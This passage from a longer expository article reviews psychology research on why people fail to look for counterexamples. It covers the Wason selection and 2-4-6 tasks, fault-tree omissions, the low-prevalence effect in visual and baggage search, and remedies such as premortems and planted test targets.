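- **2** cannot refute it either. A vowel on the back would fit the rule, and a consonant would not break it.
- **7** could have a vowel on the back, which would refute the rule.

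The correct choice is therefore A and 7. Johnson-Laird and Wason published the combined results of the first four studies in 1970. Oaksford and Chater (1994), in *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*, quote their figures:

| Cards chosen | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| A and 2 | 46% |
| A only | 33% |
| A, 2 and 7 | 7% |
| A and 7 (correct) | 4% |
| Any other choice | 10% |

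At least 90% of the participants chose A, a positive test that can refute the rule, but most left out the 7. Unlike people in the geometry experiments, they didn't have to imagine an unusual case, because the card was in front of them. Attachment to their own idea can't explain the omission either, since the experimenter had supplied the rule.

### Were the card choices sensible after all?

Oaksford and Chater argue that most people choose sensibly. On their account, people choose the cards from which they expect to learn most about whether the rule or a rival hypothesis is true, rather than looking only for a case that could refute the rule.

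Their everyday example compares the hypothesis that eating tripe makes people sick with the rival hypothesis that tripe makes no difference. You can question one of four people: someone who has eaten tripe, someone who hasn't, someone who feels sick and someone who feels well. These correspond, in that order, to the A, K, 2 and 7 cards. Only the tripe eater and the person who feels well could refute the hypothesis that tripe makes people sick.

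Oaksford and Chater measure uncertainty in bits. If you give one hypothesis a probability of *x* and the other 1 − *x*, your uncertainty is

−*x* log₂ *x* − (1 − *x*) log₂(1 − *x*)

Your uncertainty between two hypotheses is one bit when they are equally likely and zero when you are sure which is true. The expected information from a question is how much the answer will reduce that uncertainty on average.

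Suppose you are 50% confident at first that tripe always makes people sick. One person in ten has eaten tripe, and one in ten of those who haven't feels sick. If tripe always makes people sick, then among 1,000 people, all 100 who ate tripe feel sick, along with 90 of the other 900, so 100 of the 190 sick people, or 53%, have eaten tripe. If tripe makes no difference, only 10% of the sick people have eaten it.

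You now ask a sick person whether they ate tripe. There is a 31% chance that they say yes, which would raise the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 84% and leave 0.63 bits of uncertainty. If they say no, the probability falls to 34%, leaving 0.93 bits. The weighted average is 0.84 bits, down from 1 bit before you asked, so you expect to gain 0.16 bits of information.

You could instead ask the person who feels well whether they have eaten tripe. If they have, the hypothesis is false and your uncertainty is gone. The chance of that is 5%, because even if tripe is harmless, only one healthy person in ten has eaten it. The other 95% of the time, the answer raises the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 53%. The expected gain is 0.05 bits, about a third of what you expect from asking the sick person.

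The result depends on both properties being rare. The last column of this table repeats the calculation assuming that half of all people have eaten tripe and half of the others feel sick.

| Person asked | Matching card | Gain if both are rare (10%) | Gain if both are common (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ate tripe | A | 0.76 bits | 0.31 bits |
| Did not eat tripe | K | 0 | 0 |
| Feels sick | 2 | 0.16 bits | 0.02 bits |
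| Feels well | 7 | 0.05 bits | 0.31 bits |

When the properties are rare, the cards from most to least informative are A, 2, 7 and K, and people choose the more informative cards more often. In an experiment with 351 participants that Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017) discuss in *The Wason Selection Task*, 69% chose the card corresponding to A, 49% the one for 2, 26% the one for 7 and 19% the one for K. Oaksford and Chater argue that the properties people connect in everyday causal claims are usually rare, so the participants are applying a good everyday habit in the laboratory.

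The account works better for some rules than for others. In *Optimal data selection*, Oaksford and Chater consider the rule that a card with an A has a 2 on the other side. Both are rare, since one letter in 26 is an A and one digit in ten is a 2. If the rule is instead that a card with a vowel has an even number on the other side, the shares are 5 in 26 and one in two. The 1994 formula then gives 0.10 bits for the 7 card and 0.02 for the 2 card, which favours the 7 card, the one most people leave out. The account can explain their choices under this rule only by assuming that they treat even numbers as rare when they are not.

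The wording of the task raises another difficulty. In the version that Ragni and colleagues describe, the experimenter asks whether the rule is true of the four cards on the table. Nothing on the back of the 2 card can make the rule false of those four cards, so turning it over is informative only if participants treat the cards as a sample and wonder whether the rule is true of the whole pack. They might well do so, because the experimenter also tells them that the cards come from a pack.

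Oaksford and Chater's later version of the model also allows the rule to have exceptions. "If you turn the key, the car starts" is a useful rule even though cars sometimes fail to start, and one failure is no reason to give it up. People who are used to such rules have less reason to look for a single counterexample. But the habit of not looking serves them badly when the claim is that something *never* happens.

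### What 228 experiments settled

Ragni and colleagues combined 228 experiments on the selection task. Many of these reported only the four most common choices: A alone, A and 2, A and 7, and all three. The percentages here therefore cover only participants who made one of these choices. In 104 experiments with abstract rules about letters, numbers and the like, 19% of these participants correctly chose A and 7, and only 24% chose the 7 at all, with or without the 2. On the same basis, about 4% chose correctly in the first four studies, so later participants did better, though most were still wrong.

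The share of correct answers rose to 29% in 44 experiments with everyday rules, such as one about destinations and means of transport. It reached 64% in 80 experiments in which people looked for someone who might be breaking a rule, such as a minimum age for drinking beer. So the low figures for abstract rules don't measure a fixed limit on what people can do.

Ragni and colleagues counted at least 15 theories proposed to explain these choices. They tried to eliminate as many as possible, partly by testing whether people choose each card independently of the others. For the experiment with 351 participants, they ran 10,000 computer simulations in which each card was selected independently, with the same probability as in the real data. The real combinations were more predictable than those in any simulation, which counts against every theory that assumes independent choices.

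In 1970, Johnson-Laird and Wason published a theory of how people choose cards in the selection task. It holds that people without insight into the task select only cards that the rule mentions, either A alone or A and 2. People with partial insight consider all four cards and may add the 7 because it could refute the rule. People with full insight choose only A and 7. *50 years of the selection task* (Khemlani, 2018) reports that this theory fitted the results in the published meta-analysis better than its one remaining rival.

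In the rival mathematical model, from Klauer, Stahl and Erdfelder's *The Abstract Selection Task* (2007), some choices result from reasoning about the rule and others from processes that affect each card separately. Klauer and David Kellen rejected the meta-analysis's conclusion. According to their abstract in *Ragni and Johnson-Laird ask* (2020), some of the predictions used to eliminate theories are poor tests of them. They also found that the favoured model often fails to account for the data and is "non-identifiable", meaning that different settings of the model can produce the same predictions, so the data cannot show which is right.

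Ragni and Johnson-Laird replied that a theory should explain how people test hypotheses, and that fitting the frequencies of rare guesses does little to explain that. Kellen and Klauer (2020) answered that much of the reply rested on confusions and that it misrepresented some of their main points. Researchers still disagree about the mental process.

It does not change the figures for the 7 card, which any of these theories has to explain. Despite these figures, people may still see the point of a counterexample. Khemlani reports that when participants made repeated choices and received feedback, they switched from cards that matched the rule to cards that could refute it. But in the standard task, which has an abstract rule and no feedback or other prompt, most people leave out the 7, one of only two cards that could refute the rule.

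## What makes people better at finding counterexamples?

In the standard versions of Wason's tasks, people work alone on a claim they have no particular reason to doubt. Researchers have changed these conditions and measured how often people try a case that could refute the claim, and how often they reach the right answer. Some changes improve only one of these measures.

### Someone else's idea

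Cowley and Byrne (2005), in *When Falsification is the Only Path to Truth*, gave 32 members of the public the 2-4-6 task along with a hypothesis, "even numbers ascending in twos". They told half the participants that the hypothesis was their own and the other half that it belonged to someone called Peter. The true rule was still any increasing numbers. Participants noted whether they expected each set of numbers they tried to fit the rule. A set like 5, 10, 15 breaks the hypothesis, so it counted as a deliberate refutation if the participant expected it to fit the rule.

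Participants deliberately tried to refute the hypothesis in 32% of tests when it was Peter's and 7% when it was supposedly their own, but this difference was not statistically reliable. Reliably more people rejected the hypothesis when it was Peter's (ten of 16) than when it was supposedly their own (four of 16). None of the participants had invented it, so pride of authorship can't explain the result.

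*Hypothesis Falsification in the 2-4-6 Number Sequence Test* (Cowley-Cunningham, 2015) describes further groups of 16 from the same series of experiments. In two groups that tested Peter's hypothesis with no other help, nine and 13 people rejected it. In another group that tested it as their own, six did. Altogether, 32 of 48 people rejected the wrong hypothesis when it was Peter's, compared with 10 of 32 when it was their own. When Peter's hypothesis was the true rule, all 16 people who tested it without knowing it was true accepted it, so people were not simply rejecting whatever Peter believed.

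Competition had a different effect. When Cowley-Cunningham told 16 students that an opponent was testing the same hypothesis, 62% of their tests were negative, meaning the sets did not fit the hypothesis, compared with 21% among students without an opponent. But the students expected most of these sets to get a "no", which would have supported their hypothesis, and deliberate refutations stayed at 8%. A set like 5, 10, 15 refutes the hypothesis whatever the tester expects, but Cowley-Cunningham reports that the students tended to ignore answers that refuted their hypothesis. Nine of the 16 rejected the hypothesis, compared with six of 16 without an opponent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

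People can learn to look for flaws in their own ideas. In Cowley and Byrne's *Chess Masters' Hypothesis Testing* (2004), five chess masters and five experienced but weaker players thought aloud while choosing moves in three positions. They then judged whether each sequence of moves they had considered would turn out well or badly for them, and a chess program checked their judgments. On average, the masters correctly foresaw a bad outcome in 3.2 sequences and the weaker players in 1.2. The evidence is thin because only ten players took part, and the masters also considered more sequences. The masters may have been better at refuting their plans because they knew more about how a plan can fail, or because years of playing against opponents had taught them to look for flaws.

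### A claim people want to be false

People who dislike a claim have a reason to look for exceptions to it. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002), in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, suggest that people ask "Can I believe this?" about a welcome claim and "Must I believe this?" about an unwelcome one. In their first experiment, 44 Cornell students completed a questionnaire that classified their emotions as strong and changeable or weak and stable. The students then had to test the claim that, in a study of monks and rabbis, everyone of one emotional type had died early.

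Four cards stood for four of the monks and rabbis. Two showed a person's emotional type and two showed whether the person had died early or late. The students had to choose two cards to turn over, and the correct choices were the type named in the claim and "late death", which corresponds to the 7 in the standard task. When the claim was about their own type, and so implied that they might die young, 46% of the students chose correctly, compared with 10% when it was about the other type.

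The second experiment used stereotypes that the students themselves supplied, and let them choose any number of cards:

| Stereotype tested | Students | Correct choice |
|---|---|---|
| Negative, about their own group | 31 | 52% |
| Negative, about another group | 25 | 16% |
| Positive, about their own group | 14 | 14% |
| Positive, about another group | 10 | 20% |

Familiarity doesn't explain the 52%, because students did no better with positive stereotypes about their own group. The unpleasantness of the claim doesn't explain it either, because negative stereotypes about other groups didn't improve performance. In both experiments nearly everyone chose the card for the A, so the improvement came from more participants choosing the card that people usually leave out.

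Wanting to be right doesn't have the same effect. Dawson and colleagues note that earlier researchers had offered participants money, or threatened to take some away, but this did little to improve their performance. They also doubt that their students learned a general method. A student who thinks "this can't be right" looks for a counterexample without necessarily knowing why that works, and may do no better on the next abstract problem.

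Both experiments come from one laboratory, and later results on politics were less simple. In *The Wished-For Always Wins Until the Winner Was Inevitable All Along*, participants did a selection task just before or just after the 2012 US presidential election, judging claims that a certain kind of candidate always wins. Their performance depended on a combination of their ideology, the candidate the claim favoured and the timing, so disliking a claim did not always have the same effect.

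### Looking for rule-breakers

In the meta-analysis of selection tasks, participants scored highest when they looked for people breaking a social rule. In the best-known version, by Richard Griggs and James Cox (1982), students imagined they were police officers enforcing the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. The cards showed a beer drinker, a Coke drinker, a 22-year-old and a 16-year-old. About three quarters of the students correctly chose the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.

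Griggs and Cox thought people did well because they could remember cases of under-age drinking. Leda Cosmides (1989) tested this explanation with rules from invented cultures, which nobody could remember seeing broken. One rule allowed a man to eat cassava root, a prized food, only if he had a facial tattoo. Most people still chose the cards that could reveal a cheat, someone who took the benefit without being entitled to it. According to Discover's *Cheating on the Brain*, Cosmides and her colleague John Tooby concluded that natural selection had given people a system for detecting cheats, because small bands of early humans could hold together only if their members obeyed social rules. The same article reports that critics such as Dan Sperber thought Cosmides and Tooby were claiming too much about human reasoning.

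Another of Cosmides's results suggests that her participants weren't looking for counterexamples as such. She reversed the rule to say that if a man has a tattoo, he eats cassava root. A counterexample would now be a tattooed man who doesn't eat it. Most people instead chose the cards for the man eating cassava root and the man without a tattoo, which could reveal a cheat but not a counterexample.

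The usual objection to comparing these results with those of the standard task is that the two tasks pose different logical problems. Students in the standard task have to find out whether a rule is true, while the "police officers" take the rule for granted and look for people breaking it. A 16-year-old with a beer breaks the law but doesn't make it false. The success of the "police officers" therefore doesn't show that social content makes people better at testing whether a claim is true. But when the claim is that nobody breaks the rule, the two tasks are the same, because a single offender is a counterexample. Presenting such a claim as a search for offenders may help people test it.

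### Arguing in a group

David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) gave the selection task to 32 students working alone and to 20 groups of five or six. Only 9% of the individuals chose the correct cards, but 75% of the groups did.

A group could do better just because it is more likely to contain someone who knows the answer. If each member has a 9% chance of solving the problem alone, the chance that at least one member does is 1 − 0.91⁵, or about 38%, in a group of five and 43% in a group of six. The groups did much better than that, which suggests that they worked out answers their members would not have found alone. However, the 9% represents only three students. If the true rate was 20%, groups that always adopted a correct member's answer would succeed 67% to 74% of the time, which is close to the observed result. Even then, the members with the right answer would have had to convince the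 others.

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber (2011) argue that reasoning evolved mainly to produce arguments that convince others and to evaluate the arguments others make. In their view, people are content with weak reasons for their own views because a listener will object if the reasons aren't good enough. People are stricter as listeners because they risk being misled.

Mercier and other colleagues tested this account in 2016 by showing participants one of their own earlier arguments as if somebody else had written it. More than half of those who didn't notice the trick rejected the argument. They were more likely to reject it if their original answer had been wrong. Like the experiments with Peter, this suggests that people can find flaws but don't look for them as hard in their own ideas. It also suggests that groups may miss a mistake that all their members make at the start, because nobody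 has to defend it.

### Being told to refute

Telling people to look for counterexamples may not be enough. Cowley-Cunningham describes an experiment by Fenna Poletiek (1996) in which people had to try to get their own hypothesis about the 2-4-6 rule rejected. Of their tests, 32% were positive tests that they expected to get a "yes", compared with 86% among people who were told only to test their hypothesis. But most of the other tests were sets that broke the hypothesis and that people expected to get a "no". Only 6% were deliberate refutations.

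Poletiek concluded that the instruction makes little sense to people, because a hypothesis is their best guess and they can't sincerely expect it to be wrong. Cowley-Cunningham objects that each participant produced only three sets and that the analysis covered only the first. Other studies had found that negative tests tend to appear later.

The evidence is mixed on whether telling people to try to disconfirm their ideas helps them find the right answer. When Ryan Tweney and colleagues (1980) gave this instruction, people changed the sets they tried but were no more likely to discover the rule. Michael and Margaret Gorman (1984) did find an improvement, according to *Training People to Think in Opposites Facilitates the Falsification Process* (Branchini, Burro and Bianchi, 2023). *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* (Branchini, Bianchi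 and Burro, 2025) calls the results controversial and reports that the instruction helped in a card game and in a modified version of the 2-4-6 task, but not in the original.

Dawson and colleagues describe the gains from such instructions in the selection task as generally modest. One of the better results came from an experiment that also gave participants a reason to be suspicious. They tested the claim that a drug makes people immune to AIDS, and learned that its manufacturer might be disreputable. About 35% chose the correct cards.

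### Having an alternative in mind

People may find it easier to refute a hypothesis if they have another one to compare it with. Cowley-Cunningham tested this in two experiments with 16 people in each group. Everyone tested Peter's hypothesis, "even numbers ascending in twos". Most groups also heard what another participant, James, thought the rule was, but not whether he was right.

| Experiment | James's idea | Deliberate refutations | Rejected Peter's idea | Found the rule |
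|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Increasing numbers (correct) | 42% | 81% | 50% |
| First | Goes up in twos | 48% | 94% | 44% |
| First | Even, goes up in twos, ends in 2, 4, 6 | 23% | 69% | 12% |
| Second | Increasing numbers (correct) | 35% | 69% | 50% |
| Second | "Something else" | 45% | 81% | 31% |
| Second | None | 42% | 81% | 19% |

In the second experiment, people who heard no alternative to Peter's idea tried to refute it about as often as the others and rejected it at least as often, but few of them went on to find the true rule. Half of those who heard the correct rule from James found it, which is unsurprising. Of those who heard "goes up in twos", 44% found the true rule, which is more informative because that idea is also wrong. It is broader than Peter's, and may have led people to drop one property of 2, 4, 6 at a time.

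The groups were small, so 50%, 31% and 19% represent eight, five and three people. Cowley-Cunningham says the differences in how many people found the rule were reliable in both experiments. On the usual test, however, the reported statistics correspond to p-values of about 0.06 and 0.08, just above the conventional limit of 0.05.

Tweney and colleagues had found a more effective way to give people an alternative. They asked participants to discover two rules, called DAX and MED. Sets of increasing numbers were DAX and all other sets were MED, and the experimenter answered "DAX" or "MED" instead of "yes" or "no". According to Branchini and colleagues, about 60% of people in such experiments state the DAX rule correctly on their first attempt, compared with about 20% in the original task.

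One likely reason is that people can now refute a wrong idea by using their usual method, which is to try examples they expect to fit. Someone who thinks that DAX numbers go up in twos may suppose that MED numbers don't, and try 2, 4, 7 as an example of MED. The experimenter answers "DAX", which refutes the idea about DAX. The person didn't set out to refute anything, but their positive test of the idea about MED was also a negative test of the idea about DAX.

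A second rule isn't always enough. Maggie Gale and Linden Ball (2012) gave people different examples of MED at the start. About 75% succeeded when the example was 6, 4, 2, which differs from 2, 4, 6 only in direction, compared with about 34% for 9, 8, 1 and about 20% for 4, 4, 4. An alternative seems to help most when it draws attention to the property that matters.

Rossi and colleagues (2001) changed the problem instead of people's method of testing. The rule was decreasing numbers, and the experimenter presented 2, 4, 6 as a set that broke it. Many people guessed that the rule was increasing odd numbers, tried sets like 3, 5, 7 and got a "no". Positive tests like these could now refute their guesses, and more than half found the rule on their first attempt.

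### Thinking in opposites

Branchini and colleagues wanted a method that didn't rely on the experimenter choosing a helpful example. They taught people to list the properties of 2, 4, 6, such as "even" or "increasing", and then test new sets that each reversed one property. If a new set still fits the rule, the reversed property doesn't matter. The training used shapes instead of numbers to avoid giving away the relevant properties.

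In the 2023 experiment, 47 of the 60 people who had this training found the rule within three attempts, compared with 22 of the 60 who didn't have it. Twenty-seven of the trained group and three of the untrained group found it on their first attempt. The training might have worked only because it made people examine the numbers more carefully, so the 2025 experiment added a group of 60 who listed the properties but not their opposites. Only 23 of them found the rule, so listing properties alone didn't help.

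The 2025 paper reports the same success rates for the other two groups as the 2023 paper, equivalent to 47 and 22 out of 60. This could be a coincidence, but the experiments may share participants, so it is safer not to count the second as an independent replication.

The training raised the number of right answers without clearly raising the number of refuting tests. Trained people tried more decreasing sets, such as 6, 4, 2, and tried them sooner. These sets can't refute "goes up in twos", but getting a "no" shows that direction may matter, which many people never consider. On average, trained people tried no more sets with irregular intervals, such as 2, 4, 7, than untrained people. But they tried fewer sets before each attempt at the rule, so irregular sets may have made up a larger share of their tests.

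### Imagining that the plan has failed

A premortem applies a similar idea to plans. Before a project begins, team members imagine that it has already failed and write down why. The psychologist Gary Klein, who popularised the method, wrote in the Harvard Business Review in 2007 that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes, citing an experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington (1989).

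Mitchell and colleagues asked people to explain events that were either certain or uncertain, and either past or future. People gave longer explanations, with more specific happenings, when they treated the event as certain. Whether it was past or future made little difference. This supports telling a team that the plan *has* failed rather than asking whether it *might* fail. But the experiment did not measure whether the reasons were correct, so a longer list may contain more false alarms as well as more real dangers.

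Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) asked 178 people to evaluate a university's plan for a flu epidemic. Some did a premortem, while others used other methods, such as listing the plan's advantages and disadvantages. The premortem reduced people's confidence in the plan more than the other methods did. That is an improvement only if people had been too confident. To find out whether premortems improve forecasts, researchers would have to compare the predictions of teams that used them with how their plans turned out.

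### A target, a motive and an alternative

Most of the changes that helped people find counterexamples gave them a definite claim to attack and either a motive to attack it or an alternative to compare it with. No experiment has varied all three separately, so it isn't clear how much each contributes. A motive seems to help only if it makes people want to refute the claim. Students who feared that a claim applied to them looked for exceptions, whereas people offered money for a correct answer didn't improve. Having an opponent led students to try different numbers, but they still expected the answers to support their hypothesis.

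How much an alternative hypothesis helps depends on what counts as success. In the 2-4-6 task, people have to find the true rule as well as discover that an idea is wrong. Someone testing the claim that a system never fails can disprove it with one failure and doesn't need a replacement for it. In the last of Cowley-Cunningham's experiments, people who tested Peter's idea without any alternative rejected it 81% of the time, although few found the rule. When people test whether a system ever fails, an alternative is useful mainly as a specific idea of how it might fail, because they then know where to look.

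## Why do people decide too early that nothing is wrong?

Someone looking for ways a system could fail has to work out where to look and when to stop. A list of known dangers can suggest where to look, but people notice surprisingly little of what the list leaves out. They also tend to stop too early when they are looking for something rare.

### What a list leaves out

Engineers often use a fault tree, a diagram that starts with a failure and branches into its possible causes. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe their experiment, first published in 1978, with a fault tree for a car that won't start. The full tree had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". College students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch. One group of 93 saw the full tree. Two smaller groups, of 29 and 26, saw trees with three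 branches removed.

| Cause | Full tree | First short tree | Second short tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5% | removed | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | removed | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1% | removed | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| *Correct share for "all other problems"* | | *46.8%* | *61.1%* |

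In the first short tree, starting faults, ignition faults and mischief belonged under "all other problems". That category's share should therefore have been 39 percentage points higher than in the full tree, but it was only about six points higher. The students gave most of the removed branches' share to the branches they could still see, even though the instructions had warned that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

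Car mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience, did somewhat better. When the first short tree replaced the full one, their figure for "all other problems" rose from 6.0% to 21.5%, but it should have reached 44.1%. They made about 41% of the necessary adjustment, compared with the students' 16%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as lay people. Only 13 mechanics judged the full tree and 16 the short one, so the size of the gap is uncertain. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about a subject made smaller errors with a shortened tree but still adjusted too little.

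Leaving causes off the list can make the failure itself seem less likely. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree gave a lower overall estimate of starting failures than people who saw the full one. Splitting one branch into two also made that cause seem more important (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, *Fault Trees*, reprinted 2012). Whoever draws the tree can therefore change people's estimates without telling them anything new about cars.

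Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler later offered an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. When a car won't start, "all other problems" brings no particular cause to mind. If someone breaks that phrase down into a worn starter, a faulty ignition switch and a prank by the neighbours, the same set of events seems more likely. Describing the alternative in more detail makes them seem less likely. If the theory is right, a detailed account of the ways a plan could succeed will make its failure seem less likely.

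Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the students' judgments. The missing causes may not have come to mind (availability). Students may have counted some of them under another branch, for instance by treating a starter problem as a battery problem (ambiguity). Or they may have trusted whoever drew the tree to include the main causes (credibility). Such trust can be sensible, but a reader who relies on it does not check the list independently.

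Experts can overlook a way for a system to fail when they list the possibilities themselves. Slovic and colleagues mention the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where a single fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because their control cables ran too close together. Suppose each of five such systems fails in one emergency out of 100. If they fail independently, all five will fail in only one emergency out of ten billion. Anyone who forgets that one fire can damage all five may believe that figure, although the true risk is far higher.

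People are also too sure of judgments like these. When 66 people judged which of two causes of death was more common, the answers they rated at odds of 100 to 1 were right only 73% of the time. In another study, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the ranges did. If the engineers had judged their uncertainty correctly and independently, that would happen only once in 128 times on average.

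### Quitting too soon or demanding too much evidence

People can miss a fault even when they know what they are looking for. Psychologists study this with visual search tasks, in which people look at a display and say whether it contains a target, such as a tool among toys, birds and clothes. The quitting threshold is how much a person searches without finding the target before deciding it is absent. If the threshold is too low, the person gives up before looking at the target.

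A person can also look straight at the target and not report it. This can happen when their decision criterion, the amount of evidence they need before calling an item a target, is too strict. More time may not help them, though it does help a searcher who gives up too soon.

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search for targets in displays somewhat like those at airport security. According to *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007), they missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues suggested that people search for less and less time as they keep correctly answering "absent", until they quit before they would normally have found a target.

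Chad Peltier and Mark Becker (2016) separated the two causes by tracking people's eyes. When targets appeared in 10% of displays, 76% of the misses happened because people had never looked at the target. In the rest, they had looked at it without recognising or reporting it. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on X-ray baggage screening, likewise reports that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects and become more reluctant to report a target, so they raise fewer false alarms and find fewer targets.

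Quitting early is sometimes reasonable. Suppose people search 1,000 displays at each of the two prevalences in the 2005 experiment. They miss 35 of 500 targets when half the displays contain one, and three of ten when 1% do. Leaving false alarms aside, 6.5% of their "absent" answers are wrong at the higher prevalence and 0.3% at the lower. They search less well when targets are rare but are right more often, so their overall record gives them little reason to look harder. Like the students who called an inference valid because they had found no counterexample, they can rely on a default that is usually correct, though it is dangerous when a missed target could be a gun being taken onto an aeroplane.

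People are also more likely to miss a particular kind of target when that kind is rare. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, an article by the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players had a 92% success rate at spotting targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only a 27% success rate for the 30 rarest items, which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers, notes that between 0.5% and 1% of mammograms show cancer, and that any given sign of it can be ten times rarer. A reviewer who often finds minor faults may therefore still be poor at finding a serious kind that rarely occurs.

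### Are the misses only slips?

Fleck and Mitroff suspected that many searchers notice a rare target just after pressing the key for "absent". They asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among other objects. Half could press another key during the next display to reverse their previous answer. The table shows the share of targets each group missed.

| Displays with a target | No chance to correct | Chance to correct: first answers | Chance to correct: final answers |
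|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

The ten people who could correct their answers each saw 20 of the rarest targets, or 200 in all. They missed about 54 at first and then recovered about 34 of those. About 94% of all corrections were to misses, so people were not reversing their answers at random, and many of the misses were slips.

Fleck and Mitroff went further and concluded that rarity has no effect on misses when people can correct their answers. But the ten participants still missed 10% of the rarest targets and only 4% of the common ones. A study this small could not reliably distinguish that difference from chance, so it can't support that conclusion.

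Later results with baggage images also count against the stronger conclusion. In 2009, Michael Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe let people correct their answers while searching simulated X-ray images of bags, and they still missed many rare targets. Wolfe and colleagues had also given people "speeding tickets" for very fast answers, and people slowed down, but their miss rates stayed relatively high. Fleck and Mitroff reply that people may have waited before starting to search, in which case the extra time would not have helped.

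Fleck and Mitroff point out that radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray image, whereas their own participants took less than three seconds on average. They doubt that hasty key presses explain many misses in hospitals, and they cite a 2003 study in which prevalence had no significant effect on the accuracy of people reading X-rays. Airport screeners spend only three to five seconds on a bag, which is much closer to the pace of the laboratory task. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites later experiments that found the effect in both trained radiologists and US airport screeners.

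### Changing how people answer "nothing there"

In an approval task, a person decides whether something may go ahead, and silence or a click counts as "nothing wrong". Objecting usually takes more effort than approving. *Effortful responses change quitting strategies in visual search* (Durgin, McDaniel and Moher, 2026) varied the effort needed to report whether a vertical line was present among tilted ones. In one condition, people had to press three keys to answer "absent" and one to answer "present". The other condition reversed this.

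People missed fewer targets when answering "absent" required pressing three keys, and they took longer to give that answer. Durgin and colleagues conclude that the extra effort made people put off quitting the search. But they compared this arrangement only with one that made "present" the harder answer, so making "absent" harder may have reduced misses, or making "present" harder may have increased them. Either explanation would be a reason not to make objecting more work than approving, but only the first would show that making approval harder is better than keeping it simple.

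An instruction can also change when people stop searching. Cox, Kravitz and Mitroff (2021), in *Great expectations*, had students look for a T among shapes like the letter L. Each display had 25 items and always contained one or two targets. Half the targets were dark and easy to spot, and half were pale and hard to spot. The researchers told 39 students that they would find "0, 1, or 2 targets" and 45 students that there would be "1 or 2". They gave students up to 15 seconds for each display and did not tell them whether their answers were right.

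| Measure | Told 0, 1 or 2 | Told 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Found a single hard target | 70.3% | 82.6% |
| Found a single easy target | 91.0% | 94.5% |
| Average search when missing a hard target | 9.4 s | 13.7 s |
| False alarms with a single hard target | 3.2% | 5.8% |
| Found both targets when there were two | 56.2% | 53.1% |

The students who expected a target in every display searched longer and found more targets. Among them, 31 of 45 never gave up before time ran out on a display with a single hard target, compared with one of 39 in the other group. The difference lasted throughout the experiment. Students in the other group often stopped without finding a target, which would have confirmed their expectation that some displays had none.

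The higher rate of false alarms suggests that the instruction also lowered the decision criterion. If the same rates applied to 1,000 cases, ten of which contained a hard target, the more hopeful searchers would find about one more target and raise about 27 more false alarms. That could be worthwhile if someone can check each report in a minute, but may not be if each report stops a project for a week. The experiment could not test this directly because every display contained at least one target.

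The instruction did not help people find a second target. The students had learned to expect at least one target, and once they had found one, both groups were about equally likely to find the other. A reviewer who has to name one fault may likewise stop after finding an unimportant one. The students were not randomly assigned to the groups, which took part in successive weeks, so some of the difference between the groups could have another cause.

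A search task can be changed so that "absent" is no longer a possible answer. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which people had to choose the item that most resembled the target. The low-prevalence effect disappeared, and people frequently chose the target when it was present. But they also had to choose an item when there was no target. In baggage screening, that would mean picking an object from every harmless bag.

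Gillies and Kosovicheva therefore added a second step, in which people decided whether the item they had chosen was a target. The low-prevalence effect returned at this step. People could pick out a suspicious item but became reluctant to call it a target when targets were rare. Security screening still requires someone to make that decision.

Removing the "absent" key doesn't prevent these misses either. When people continuously watch moving objects and respond only if they see a target, they still miss rare targets more often than common ones. They can't dismiss a display early, but they may look less carefully or need more evidence before responding. A system that asks people to speak up only when they notice a problem could have the same weakness, and no one could tell from their silence how thoroughly they had looked.

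According to Becker and colleagues, several other remedies have failed. Showing people which parts of the display they had not looked at did not make their searches more thorough. Making them wait before answering did not eliminate the effect. Filming people while they searched helped them detect targets in general, but the gap between rare and common targets remained. Having two people search the same displays has had mixed results.

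### Planting targets on purpose

Many countries require airports to use Threat Image Projection, a system that inserts images of guns, explosives or other threats into the X-ray images of passengers' bags. If a screener reports the threat, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. Becker and colleagues say that screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training.

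A projected gun is a seeded fault, meaning one that someone plants on purpose to measure how often reviewers or testers find it. If a screener reports 80 of 100 projected guns, the detection rate for those images is 80%. That rate applies only to images like the ones the system projects, and a screener may do much worse with a threat that nobody thought to add. In the search for Air France Flight 447, the analysts had to estimate the detection rate without seeded faults.

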